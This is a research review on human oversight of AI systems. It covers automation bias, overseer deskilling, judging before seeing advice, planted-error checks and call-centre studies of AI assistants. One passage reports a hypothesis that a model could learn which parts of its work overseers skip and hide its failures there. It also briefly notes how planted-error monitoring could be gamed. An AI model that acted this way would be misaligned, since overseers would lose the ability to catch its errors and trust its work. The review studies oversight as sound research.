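*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 2,140 lay people simulated two kinds of government decision. Risk scores led them to give risk more weight in their decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) adds that people do this without realizing it.

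Measures of over-reliance would miss the problem because they count only cases where the advice was wrong. Suppose an assistant reports accurately on a program's speed and style, and the reviewer then forgets to check its security and misses a flaw. The assistant said nothing false, but the reviewer might have found the flaw working alone.

People don't absorb all of a system's advice, though. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, advice has the most influence when it is emphatic.

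### The argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of AI agents fit the conditions for complacency well because they have to approve the agent's steps while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans and reasoning faster than they can read them, so they take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

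An AI company may count users' approvals as successes and train on them, so tired overseers can change how the system behaves. In Bainbridge's plants, a tired operator did not change how the controller worked. If tired overseers approve any rationale that reads well, the system learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which a model learns which parts of its work overseers are unlikely to inspect and confines its failures to those parts. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

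Much of their other evidence is early. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, neither of which shows that overseers catch fewer errors. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to think adaptation will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

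Ghanem considers the idea of a naturally independent human the weakest part of the usual case for oversight. People share blind spots with one another. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people wrote independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. But an overseer only has to make different mistakes from the model, which is plausible at first because people and models learn in different ways from different material. On this view, that difference erodes with exposure to the model.

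Ghanem's main example is a 2023 study by Perry and others, in which people with a coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem infers that those with the assistant had adopted its assumptions. They may have, but these findings don't establish that they made the same mistakes as the assistant. They could have been careless instead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new experiment and treats the erosion of independence as a hypothesis.

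Even if the hypothesis is true, Ghanem does not conclude that people should have no role, because someone still has to decide what the system ought to do, answer for the results and be able to stop it. These tasks do not require approving individual actions, the kind of oversight the argument casts most doubt on.

### Do some lost skills stop mattering?

One reply is that people have always lost skills to new technology, often without much harm. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a version of this from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, who spoke at a *Newsweek* conference on AI in health. Chehade used to worry about younger surgeons who had trained in robotic surgery and in laparoscopic surgery, which uses small incisions. He feared they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went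 wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. He added that medicine has to work towards such solutions.

Open surgery was a backup that better technology replaced with another, and people could tell whether a patient was recovering without knowing how to perform it. An overseer's skill, by contrast, is one of the ways people find out that the tool is wrong. If that skill fades, the errors continue and fewer people notice them. A company might then see fewer reported errors and conclude that it had never needed the skill.

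Chehade's argument works where something else can do the checking. Ghanem gives the example of tools that test code for memory errors by fixed rules and do not share a language model's tendencies. If such a tool reliably finds a certain kind of bug, reviewers no longer need to know how to find it by hand. But a program can meet every written requirement and still give the wrong people access to a file if whoever wrote the requirements left that case out. The tool would pass that program, so a person would have to notice the problem.

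It also matters whether checking work requires being able to do it. A reviewer who could no longer write a program from scratch might still recognize a flaw in one. Bainbridge's account suggests that the two abilities decline together, since people learn how a system behaves by working with it. If people can instead remain good at checking work they can no longer do, overseers could safely lose far more skill than the critics think.

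### Was the check any good before?

Another objection is that human overseers are a weak check even without coaching, so coaching can't do much damage. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, from legislation to the manuals for particular risk scores, and concluded that people mostly can't provide it. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Many policies ask for explanations of an algorithm's recommendations, but these can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

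But people in both examples had seen the system's output before they judged. They were coached overseers in the sense used here, though with simpler tools, so their failures mostly support the critics. The examples don't show how well the same people would have judged alone.

Green's evidence on American judges is harder for the critics to explain. Judges often overrode risk scores, often to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. The four premises imply that overseers will agree with the system too much. These judges instead disagreed with it in the wrong cases, which shows that an overseer can be independent and still be a bad check.

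Green also identifies a dilemma that applies to all coaching. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use a risk score in sentencing, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to use a score unless it improves decisions, and it can only improve them by influencing them. Similarly, a coach is useful only if it sometimes changes the overseer's mind, which makes the overseer's judgment less separate from the coach's.

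A weak check can also do harm, because officials feel safer adopting a flawed system and can blame the frontline worker when it fails. Green would therefore require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and get public approval before they start. Under such a rule, a company that relied on coached overseers would have to show that those overseers catch errors.

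Some overseers do catch the AI's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were less successful with scores that were too high. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a case that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. They investigated 57% of the cases it had marked wrongly, compared with 66% of all the cases it had marked.

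The fault was unusually easy to catch because it affected the score's input data, and workers could still look up the correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues also stress that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same doubt about operators after the first generation.

### What would refute the premises

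All four premises are empirical, and so is the size of their combined effect.

The premise about lost practice would be false if working with AI for a long time did not make overseers less skilled. A test of this premise has to measure how well overseers check work, because a person may get worse at producing work but stay good at judging it.

Employers can test vigilance by planting known errors in a system's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice and call the planted errors canaries. The premise would fail if busy overseers caught as large a share of planted errors in a very reliable system as in an unreliable one. But in a system that makes one mistake in 100 cases, planting one error per 100 doubles the number of errors the overseer meets, which may restore the attention the test is meant to measure.

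The premise about terms implies that coached overseers will miss problems the assistant did not mention. The premise would be wrong if they found those problems as often as uncoached overseers did on the same cases.

Whether judgments feed back into training depends partly on developers' choices. A developer could make the premise false by not training on coached approvals, or by first auditing them against independent judgments. Where developers do train on them, finding that the resulting models make the errors overseers miss no more often than models trained on independent judgments would be evidence against the premise.

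These premises could all be true and the combined loss still be small, so the conclusion needs its own test. Ghanem proposes comparing reviewers who see the machine's verdict before recording their own with reviewers who see it afterwards, and would abandon the hypothesis if the order made no difference. But that tests the effect of seeing a verdict on a single case, and erosion is supposed to happen over time. A better test would calculate Ghanem's ratio of miss rates for the same overseers before coaching and again months later. If the ratio stayed near 1 and their catch rate did not fall, their approval would still be worth having.

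## The view that human judgment must be kept apart from the system's advice

An assistant can give an overseer a list of quotations, an argument or a finished verdict, a distinction both sides so far have mostly ignored. Some researchers think the kind of help determines whether the overseer can still check the system. They accept that advice can lead people to repeat a system's mistakes and that people can't judge everything unaided, so they would let AI do the preparation and leave the conclusion to the person. An assistant may search the web, find the relevant clause in a contract or run a program's tests, but it shouldn't give its own answer, at least until the overseer has given one.

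Ghanem proposes rules based on this view for people who review AI-written code. Reviewers would record a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation, practise without the machine on a schedule, and be given planted errors among the real ones. The best evidence on what an assistant should and shouldn't show comes from experiments by Jain and colleagues, who also tried keeping people and AI apart altogether.

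### Dividing the cases between people and AI

Hybridization separates the two judgments completely, since neither side sees the other's answer before a rule decides whose counts. Let h be the share of cases that go to people, H the people's accuracy on those cases and A the AI's accuracy on the same cases. Then

gain over using the AI alone = h × (H − A)

People who are worse than the AI overall can still add something if they are better on the cases they receive. This requires them to get some cases right that the AI gets wrong. If they made all of the AI's mistakes and others besides, they would never beat it on any group of cases, and no way of dividing the work would help.

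Someone also has to identify the cases humans should decide, without knowing the answers. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence for this. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. When it was 62% or lower, the human raters' majority answer replaced the AI's.

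Low agreement between runs was a good sign that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Its accuracy was 60.5% on the 280 sentences at or below the threshold and about 92% on the rest. The accuracy of the unaided raters' majority answer fell much less, from about 82% on the other sentences to 71.3% on these. Sending these 280 of the 1,918 sentences to the raters, who were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new set.

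This is a real improvement, but it leaves a large gap in oversight. The fact-checker made about 236 mistakes. Roughly 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 were among sentences on which the AI was confident, so no human answer could correct them. Agreement between runs measures how consistent a model is, and a model that has learned something false may well repeat it every time. Routing by confidence therefore catches a model's erratic mistakes better than its consistent ones, which most need an independent overseer.

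One remedy is to have people check a random sample of the confident cases too. In a related proposal by Ghanem, AI agents would act freely within limits a person sets in advance, and people would audit a sample of the results. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions to check, this would catch more errors than having someone approve each one, but the prediction still needs a direct test.

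### What the assistant should show

If raters copied the fact-checker on the 280 difficult sentences, there would be no benefit in asking them. Help at this stage has to improve their answers without leading them to accept the AI's wrong ones.

Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. "Evidence" means a short list of word-for-word quotations from websites, which the AI selected from its search results. "Reasoning" means the AI's breakdown of the sentence into separate claims, with an explanation of whether each was true. The table gives the raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, or the direction of the change where the exact figure matters less.

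| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Overall verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Reasoning, confidence or both, without a verdict (two groups) | Better | No clear change |
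| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, far below the 61.5% that people managed alone. The benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out, despite the on-screen warnings.

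In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this incentive, unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on it.

Raters in the group with two opposing arguments saw a simple form of debate, with one complete fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate, another arguing that it was not, and no exchange between them. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the arguments, since there was twice as much text as in any other version and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. This result is therefore not a fair measure of trained debaters.

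*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* offers a plausible account of why a quotation should be safer than a verdict. It proposes that people decide whether checking an AI's explanation is worth the effort. In its five experiments, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than doing the task from scratch, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). A quotation with a link makes checking easier, while raters can accept a verdict without checking it. However, raters took longer with every form of help than without it, and those who saw evidence were among the slowest.

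The result is also less reassuring than it looks. A fact-check can reach the wrong verdict from good quotations, so these raters did not necessarily see bad evidence when the AI was wrong. An assistant that chose one-sided quotations might mislead people just as a verdict does. Critics of coaching would add that selecting the evidence already shapes how the overseer sees the case. Factual claims are also unusually well suited to this kind of help because websites exist independently of the AI. If an overseer has to judge a new proof or an experimental design, the AI may have little to show except its own reasoning.

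The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right. Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those differences held for other sentences, the fuller version would produce higher overall accuracy wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A company that chose its help by overall accuracy might therefore choose the version most likely to make its overseers repeat the AI's mistakes.

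### Help for practised raters

Jain and colleagues then ran the evidence version again with 264 people to get enough answers for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, and using those answers raised the hybrid's accuracy to 91.3%. That is two points above the 89.3% from unaided raters, but practice may explain some of the difference, because the unaided answers came from the start of the project and the later raters could include people who had since practised the task.

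A later wave of the study included another comparison of the different kinds of help, with a new, concurrent unaided group. Individually, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the difficult ones, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a clear difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and the confidence score, were right on only 70.0% of the difficult sentences, so they would have done better without the assistant.

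The hybrids followed the same pattern. Their accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with evidence, and 88.9% with the full display. Dividing the work was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but most of the apparent benefit of evidence disappeared. Practice probably explains part of the earlier jump to 91.3%.

The experiment can't show that the assistant taught people to judge well without it. The raters had done this task both with and without help, and some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking projects. Any of that practice could explain the improvement, and so could weaker raters dropping out.

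Help that suits a beginner may hold back the same person some months later, and an employer won't notice unless some people keep working without it. The right division of labour between raters and AI will also change. The sentences being checked came from Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models are now much stronger, so ordinary raters can presumably beat them on fewer sentences.

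### Judging before seeing the advice

When the overseer must eventually see the AI's verdict, for instance to approve or reject it, the usual proposal is to make the person decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people usually form a general impression of how good the AI is rather than think through each recommendation, and that they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts this habit and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to consider an alternative.

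In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions with explanations. In one forcing design, people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately.

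On the meals where the AI was wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. With immediate advice, they found it 8% of the time, about as often as they would have by picking at random from the list. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. People followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with forcing and 64% with immediate advice. Across all meals, both kinds of advice raised accuracy from 42% to about 57%, so forcing did not reduce overall accuracy.

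People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and a busy office will be tempted to drop an unpopular step. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Ghanem cites this experiment in support of judging first, but only one of the three forcing designs required that. *To Trust or to Think* reports no significant difference between the three, so a compulsory wait might work just as well.

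In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. To test whether order mattered, they had half the participants give a rating before seeing an AI's assessment and showed the other half the assessment first. In the last of three cases, the AI contradicted the witnesses.

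Judging first gave people a large advantage on that case, but most of it disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong assessment. Before seeing it, 66.2% of them rated the case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. When the two groups then had to confirm or change the assessment, 43.2% and 34.2% answered correctly, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same outcome.

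Few people had copied the AI outright. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 gave its wrong rating, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium". Those 67 seem to have treated the AI's rating as a second opinion and compromised between it and their own. That is a reasonable way to use advice, but it doesn't work well for catching errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect in pathology experts, who gave one assessment on their own and another with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. At that rate, an expert whose own estimate was exactly right would end up about 10 points too high after seeing an AI estimate that was 20 points too high.

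Other results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial release, in which people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, where three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that research on AI advice widely uses a design in which people predict, see the advice and then decide again. Any over-reliance found in those experiments therefore occurred even though people had first made their own judgment.

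The evidence for keeping the judgment a person makes before seeing the AI's advice is much stronger than the evidence for trusting their final one. An employer that stores only the final answer loses the independent opinion. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first and use the AI as a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling disagreements.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the unaided overseer would disagree with the model on 30, and someone would have to review four cases for each error found. That may be acceptable for criminal sentences but too much work for routine code.

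Asking people to judge first also assumes that their judgment is worth recording. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that forcing methods assume people know when a question is beyond their expertise. An employment lawyer who checks an AI's answer on tax law may write down a confident opinion that is wrong. Yang and Ma propose that the AI adjust its warnings to a profile of the user's expertise. In their pilot, models given a profile of a language-technology specialist added warnings to 3.3% of computing questions and to every medical and legal one. This shows that the models can follow a profile, but the pilot had no human users, so it can't show that the warnings improve anyone's judgment.

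### Practising without the assistant

Judging a case before seeing the system's advice protects the overseer's opinion on that case, but it does less for someone who has used the assistant for years and no longer has much of an opinion to record. The proposed safeguard is regular work without AI, modelled on aviation, where pilots practise flying by hand because the autopilot does so much of the ordinary flying. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators of industrial plants take manual control for a short time each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

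*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. At the conference Tanner reported on, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," and asked which skills clinicians need to retain.

The evidence for a practice schedule comes from other kinds of work, and it doesn't establish how much practice an overseer of AI would need. Jain and colleagues' raters improved, which suggests that practice at checking helps, but they had worked under too many different conditions for the study to show that unaided practice caused the improvement.

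Practicing unaided for half a day every two weeks would take 5% of an overseer's working time. Practice on live cases would also lead to more mistakes, because unaided people reject more good answers. Using old cases with known answers avoids this and lets the employer measure each person's unaided catch rate, which Ghanem recommends as a regular test of competence. The drawback is that a collection of old cases contains only the errors that somebody found. Bainbridge saw the same problem in simulators, since nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about.

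### Planting errors

An overseer who stays in practice may still defer to the assistant once it is back on. Planted errors are meant to address this. In airport security, software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, and the screener finds out afterwards whether the weapon was real. This gives screeners something to find in a job where real weapons are rare, and managers can measure how many the screeners miss.

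The argument that planted errors keep overseers alert to AI errors rests on analogy and on the older complacency research that Ghanem cites. But Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues have already used planted errors with AI to measure performance in their experiments on critics.

Measuring how often an overseer catches errors takes a fair number of planted errors. If the true catch rate is 75%, an estimate from 20 planted errors will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and one from 100 by about 4. Each planted error takes time to review, and someone has to remove any that the overseer misses before they reach a customer or a patient. Overseers may also learn to recognise them. Ghanem recommends changing the set regularly, partly because an attacker who learned its contents could design around it.

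A harder problem is choosing errors to plant that resemble the model's own. If overseers catch 75% of the planted errors and also find 30 genuine ones, a manager who assumes they catch both kinds at the same rate would estimate that there were 40 genuine errors (30 ÷ 0.75) and that overseers missed 10. But the coached overseer in the earlier example caught 75% of planted errors and only 30% of the model's. At that rate, there would be 100 genuine errors and overseers would have missed 70, seven times the manager's estimate.

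To reduce this risk, an employer could plant real mistakes that the model made in the past and an independent audit uncovered, though this would still leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Ghanem also recommends a warning sign that takes much less work to check, which is a mismatch between how often overseers override the system and how often it is known to be wrong. Someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

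### Using a separate assistant

The remaining safeguard is to get advice from an assistant other than the overseen model. If the assistant doesn't share the model's blind spots, an overseer who relies on it too heavily will at least avoid repeating the model's mistakes.

Suppose a model makes ten errors and the overseer always copies the assistant. If the assistant is closely related to the model and endorses nine of the errors, the overseer catches one. If the assistant was trained differently and endorses only three, the overseer catches seven. Separating the assistant from the model can therefore greatly increase the number of errors caught, even when the overseer contributes no judgment.

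Getting real separation is harder than changing suppliers. Ghanem lists six things that two systems may have in common:

- training data
- the underlying model
- training methods and supplier
- the surrounding software and instructions
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

A new supplier resolves the third item and part of the second. An employer would therefore have to measure how much the two systems' errors overlap, and do so again whenever either system changed.

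The evidence for this safeguard comes mainly from studies of software rather than of people with a separate adviser. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Ron and others in which AI agents wrote many versions of the same program. Taking the majority output of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a similar study by Nogueira and others, combining five programs from different models helped, but less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

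Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was not really separate in this sense, because it was a Gemini model checking Gemini's sentences. The raters who saw only evidence seem to have been protected because the quotations came from websites, which neither model had written. Conventional software tests can provide similar outside evidence for code. An assistant that supplies such evidence may help an overseer more than a second model that gives its own opinions.

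Even when a second model makes different mistakes from the first, an overseer who simply copies its answers may be unnecessary. The person who copied the separate assistant caught seven in ten errors, but the company could have caught the same errors by comparing the two systems' answers automatically. It could then ask a person about only the cases where the systems disagreed, and hide both answers until that person had decided.

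## What call centres show about learning, reliance and convergence

Most of the experiments described so far followed people through a short series of cases, which gave them too little time to learn much from an assistant or become dependent on one. Call centres have longer records, because their software logs every message and some companies have given AI help to thousands of workers. These workers' job is to serve customers rather than to oversee AI, but many times a day they have to decide whether an assistant's suggestion is good enough to send.

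### An assistant that learned from the best workers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most were in the Philippines. The workers answered technical questions in chats that averaged about 40 minutes, and spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past chats, labelled by whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. During a chat, the assistant showed the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. The worker could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and the customer saw only what the worker sent. The assistant offered nothing on topics with too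 little training data.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the introductory sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results after getting access with the change over the same months among workers who did not yet have it or never got it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between workers and seasonal effects such as tax season. Managers decided who went first, which could bias the comparison, but estimates based on when each team started gave gains at least as large.

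With the assistant, workers solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% increase from 1.97. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. Neither the share of problems they solved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. Newcomers who had it did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the suggestions may distract the best workers, or that these workers may send an adequate suggestion instead of writing something better. This is a concern for oversight because a company would rely on its most skilled reviewers to catch what the assistant misses.

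The assistant also shortened chats most when the problem was moderately rare, by about 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems. Workers already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets. The assistant had enough examples of less common problems to be useful, while most individual workers had seen too few. It makes good economic sense for the assistant to help most with these problems, but they are also the ones on which a worker is least able to tell whether a suggestion is right.

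### When the assistant stopped working

Someone who works faster with an assistant may have learned from it or may just be relying on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues investigated this using software failures that took the assistant down for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions rose that morning to almost 100%, from the usual 30 to 40%.

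The researchers identified the assistant's largest failures from the developer's records and compared the length of chats during them with chats from before the workers had the assistant. Chats during failures were about 15 to 25% shorter, and the difference grew with experience of the assistant. Workers were hardly faster than before when a failure came one month after they got access, but clearly faster when it came after three months.

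Workers who followed many of the assistant's suggestions in their first month stayed faster during its failures. Those who had rarely followed them showed no improvement then, even after having the assistant for a long time.

This is evidence against the simplest fear about deskilling, that people who have relied on an assistant will struggle as soon as it is unavailable. It has several weaknesses as evidence of learning. Failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Taken at face value, they even imply that workers improved more without the assistant than with it, since chats were only 10 to 15% shorter when it was running. It seems more likely that the chats during failures differed in some way, perhaps because customers happened to have easier problems. Workers also chose how much advice to follow, so those who followed a lot may have been keen learners who would have improved anyway.

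The bigger weakness for the question of oversight is that the test measures chat duration. The company's data did not show whether a worker solved the problem in each chat, and a worker who quickly gives the wrong diagnosis also has a short chat. The test therefore shows that some workers kept their speed, but it can't show that their judgment improved. Speed would be an even more ambiguous measure for overseers, because the fastest way to review is to approve everything unread.

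A better test would switch the assistant off at random times and count the errors people caught. But even a good result would not show that their judgment was independent of the assistant's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers learn by trying the assistant's suggestions and seeing how customers respond. If so, they retain the assistant's way of handling a case during an outage. A reviewer who has learned from an assistant in this way may keep missing the errors it misses, even when it is off and they cannot defer to it.

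### Writing more alike

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the workers' writing converged. They used a language model that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Each list can stand for an arrow in space, and *cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

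Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, while |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

The average similarity between chats by high-skilled and low-skilled workers held steady at 0.55 among workers without the assistant, but rose to 0.61 among those with it. For comparison, before the assistant arrived, a single worker's own chats from one month to the next had a similarity of 0.67. The assistant therefore closed about half of the gap between 0.55 and 0.67. Low-skilled workers changed their writing more, which suggests that the convergence came mostly from them writing more like high-skilled workers.

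Some of this convergence presumably comes from workers pasting in the assistant's text. They used 38% of its suggestions on average, and two workers who send the same sentence will write alike even if neither has learned anything. Customers' questions may also have changed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the analysis only suggestive.

Workers who use similar wording also don't necessarily make similar mistakes. Two workers can open with the same apology and reach different diagnoses, or write in different styles and overlook the same fault. Measuring shared mistakes requires cases with known answers, which this company did not have, so evidence on whether opinions and errors converge has to come from other experiments.

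### Where the next assistant gets its training data

Workers followed more advice the longer they had the assistant. The third of workers who followed it least at first used fewer than 20% of its suggestions, but raised that rate by more than half within five months. People with over a year in the job were initially more sceptical than newcomers, but by the fifth month they followed the advice as often.

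The most skilled workers increased their use of the assistant as fast as everyone else, even though they gained little speed and lost a little quality. Perhaps they came to value its suggestions for benefits the data didn't measure, such as less tiring work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on it too much. The data don't identify which suggestions were wrong, so they can't confirm this or rule it out.

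The company kept using its top workers' chats to train the assistant. If those workers increasingly send what the assistant suggests, later versions will learn more from earlier versions and less from people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that such an assistant would be worse at solving new problems, because fewer original solutions would reach its training data. They found no sign of this during the study. Workers who got access later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as workers who got access earlier. But the study followed workers for only about five months after they got access, and a slow loss of variety could take much longer to matter.

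This feedback loop arises if the best workers simply stop writing their own answers, whereas the one Mitchell and colleagues describe depends on tired users approving bad work. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already ask skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and supply better ones. That might keep new ideas coming, although workers who read the AI's suggestion first may find it harder to think of something different.

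### A randomized trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, so managers' choices about who got the assistant could not bias the result. The trial ran for four weeks in early 2024 at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen workers and withheld it from another 3,045, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, usually about a refund or a shipping fee. As in the American company, workers could send, edit or ignore what it wrote.

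Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points. Workers identified the problem 7.9% faster, though whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what workers could offer had not changed, so the assistant could help workers explain a refusal but could not help them avoid it.

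These effects are small partly because many workers hardly used the assistant. In the data on ratings, access raised the share of chats in which people used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. If access affects ratings only through use, then

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points

This estimates the effect of a worker going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat. It applies to workers who used the assistant because they had access to it, and may not hold for those who never used it.

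The effects of access varied a great deal with how customers had rated the worker in the four weeks before the trial.

| Workers, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 | No clear change |
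| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

Among the top fifth, the share of dissatisfied customers also rose by 7 percentage points. This loss is much larger than the small declines in *Generative AI at Work*, although the "top performers" here were the best of a group who had been in the job for about four months on average.

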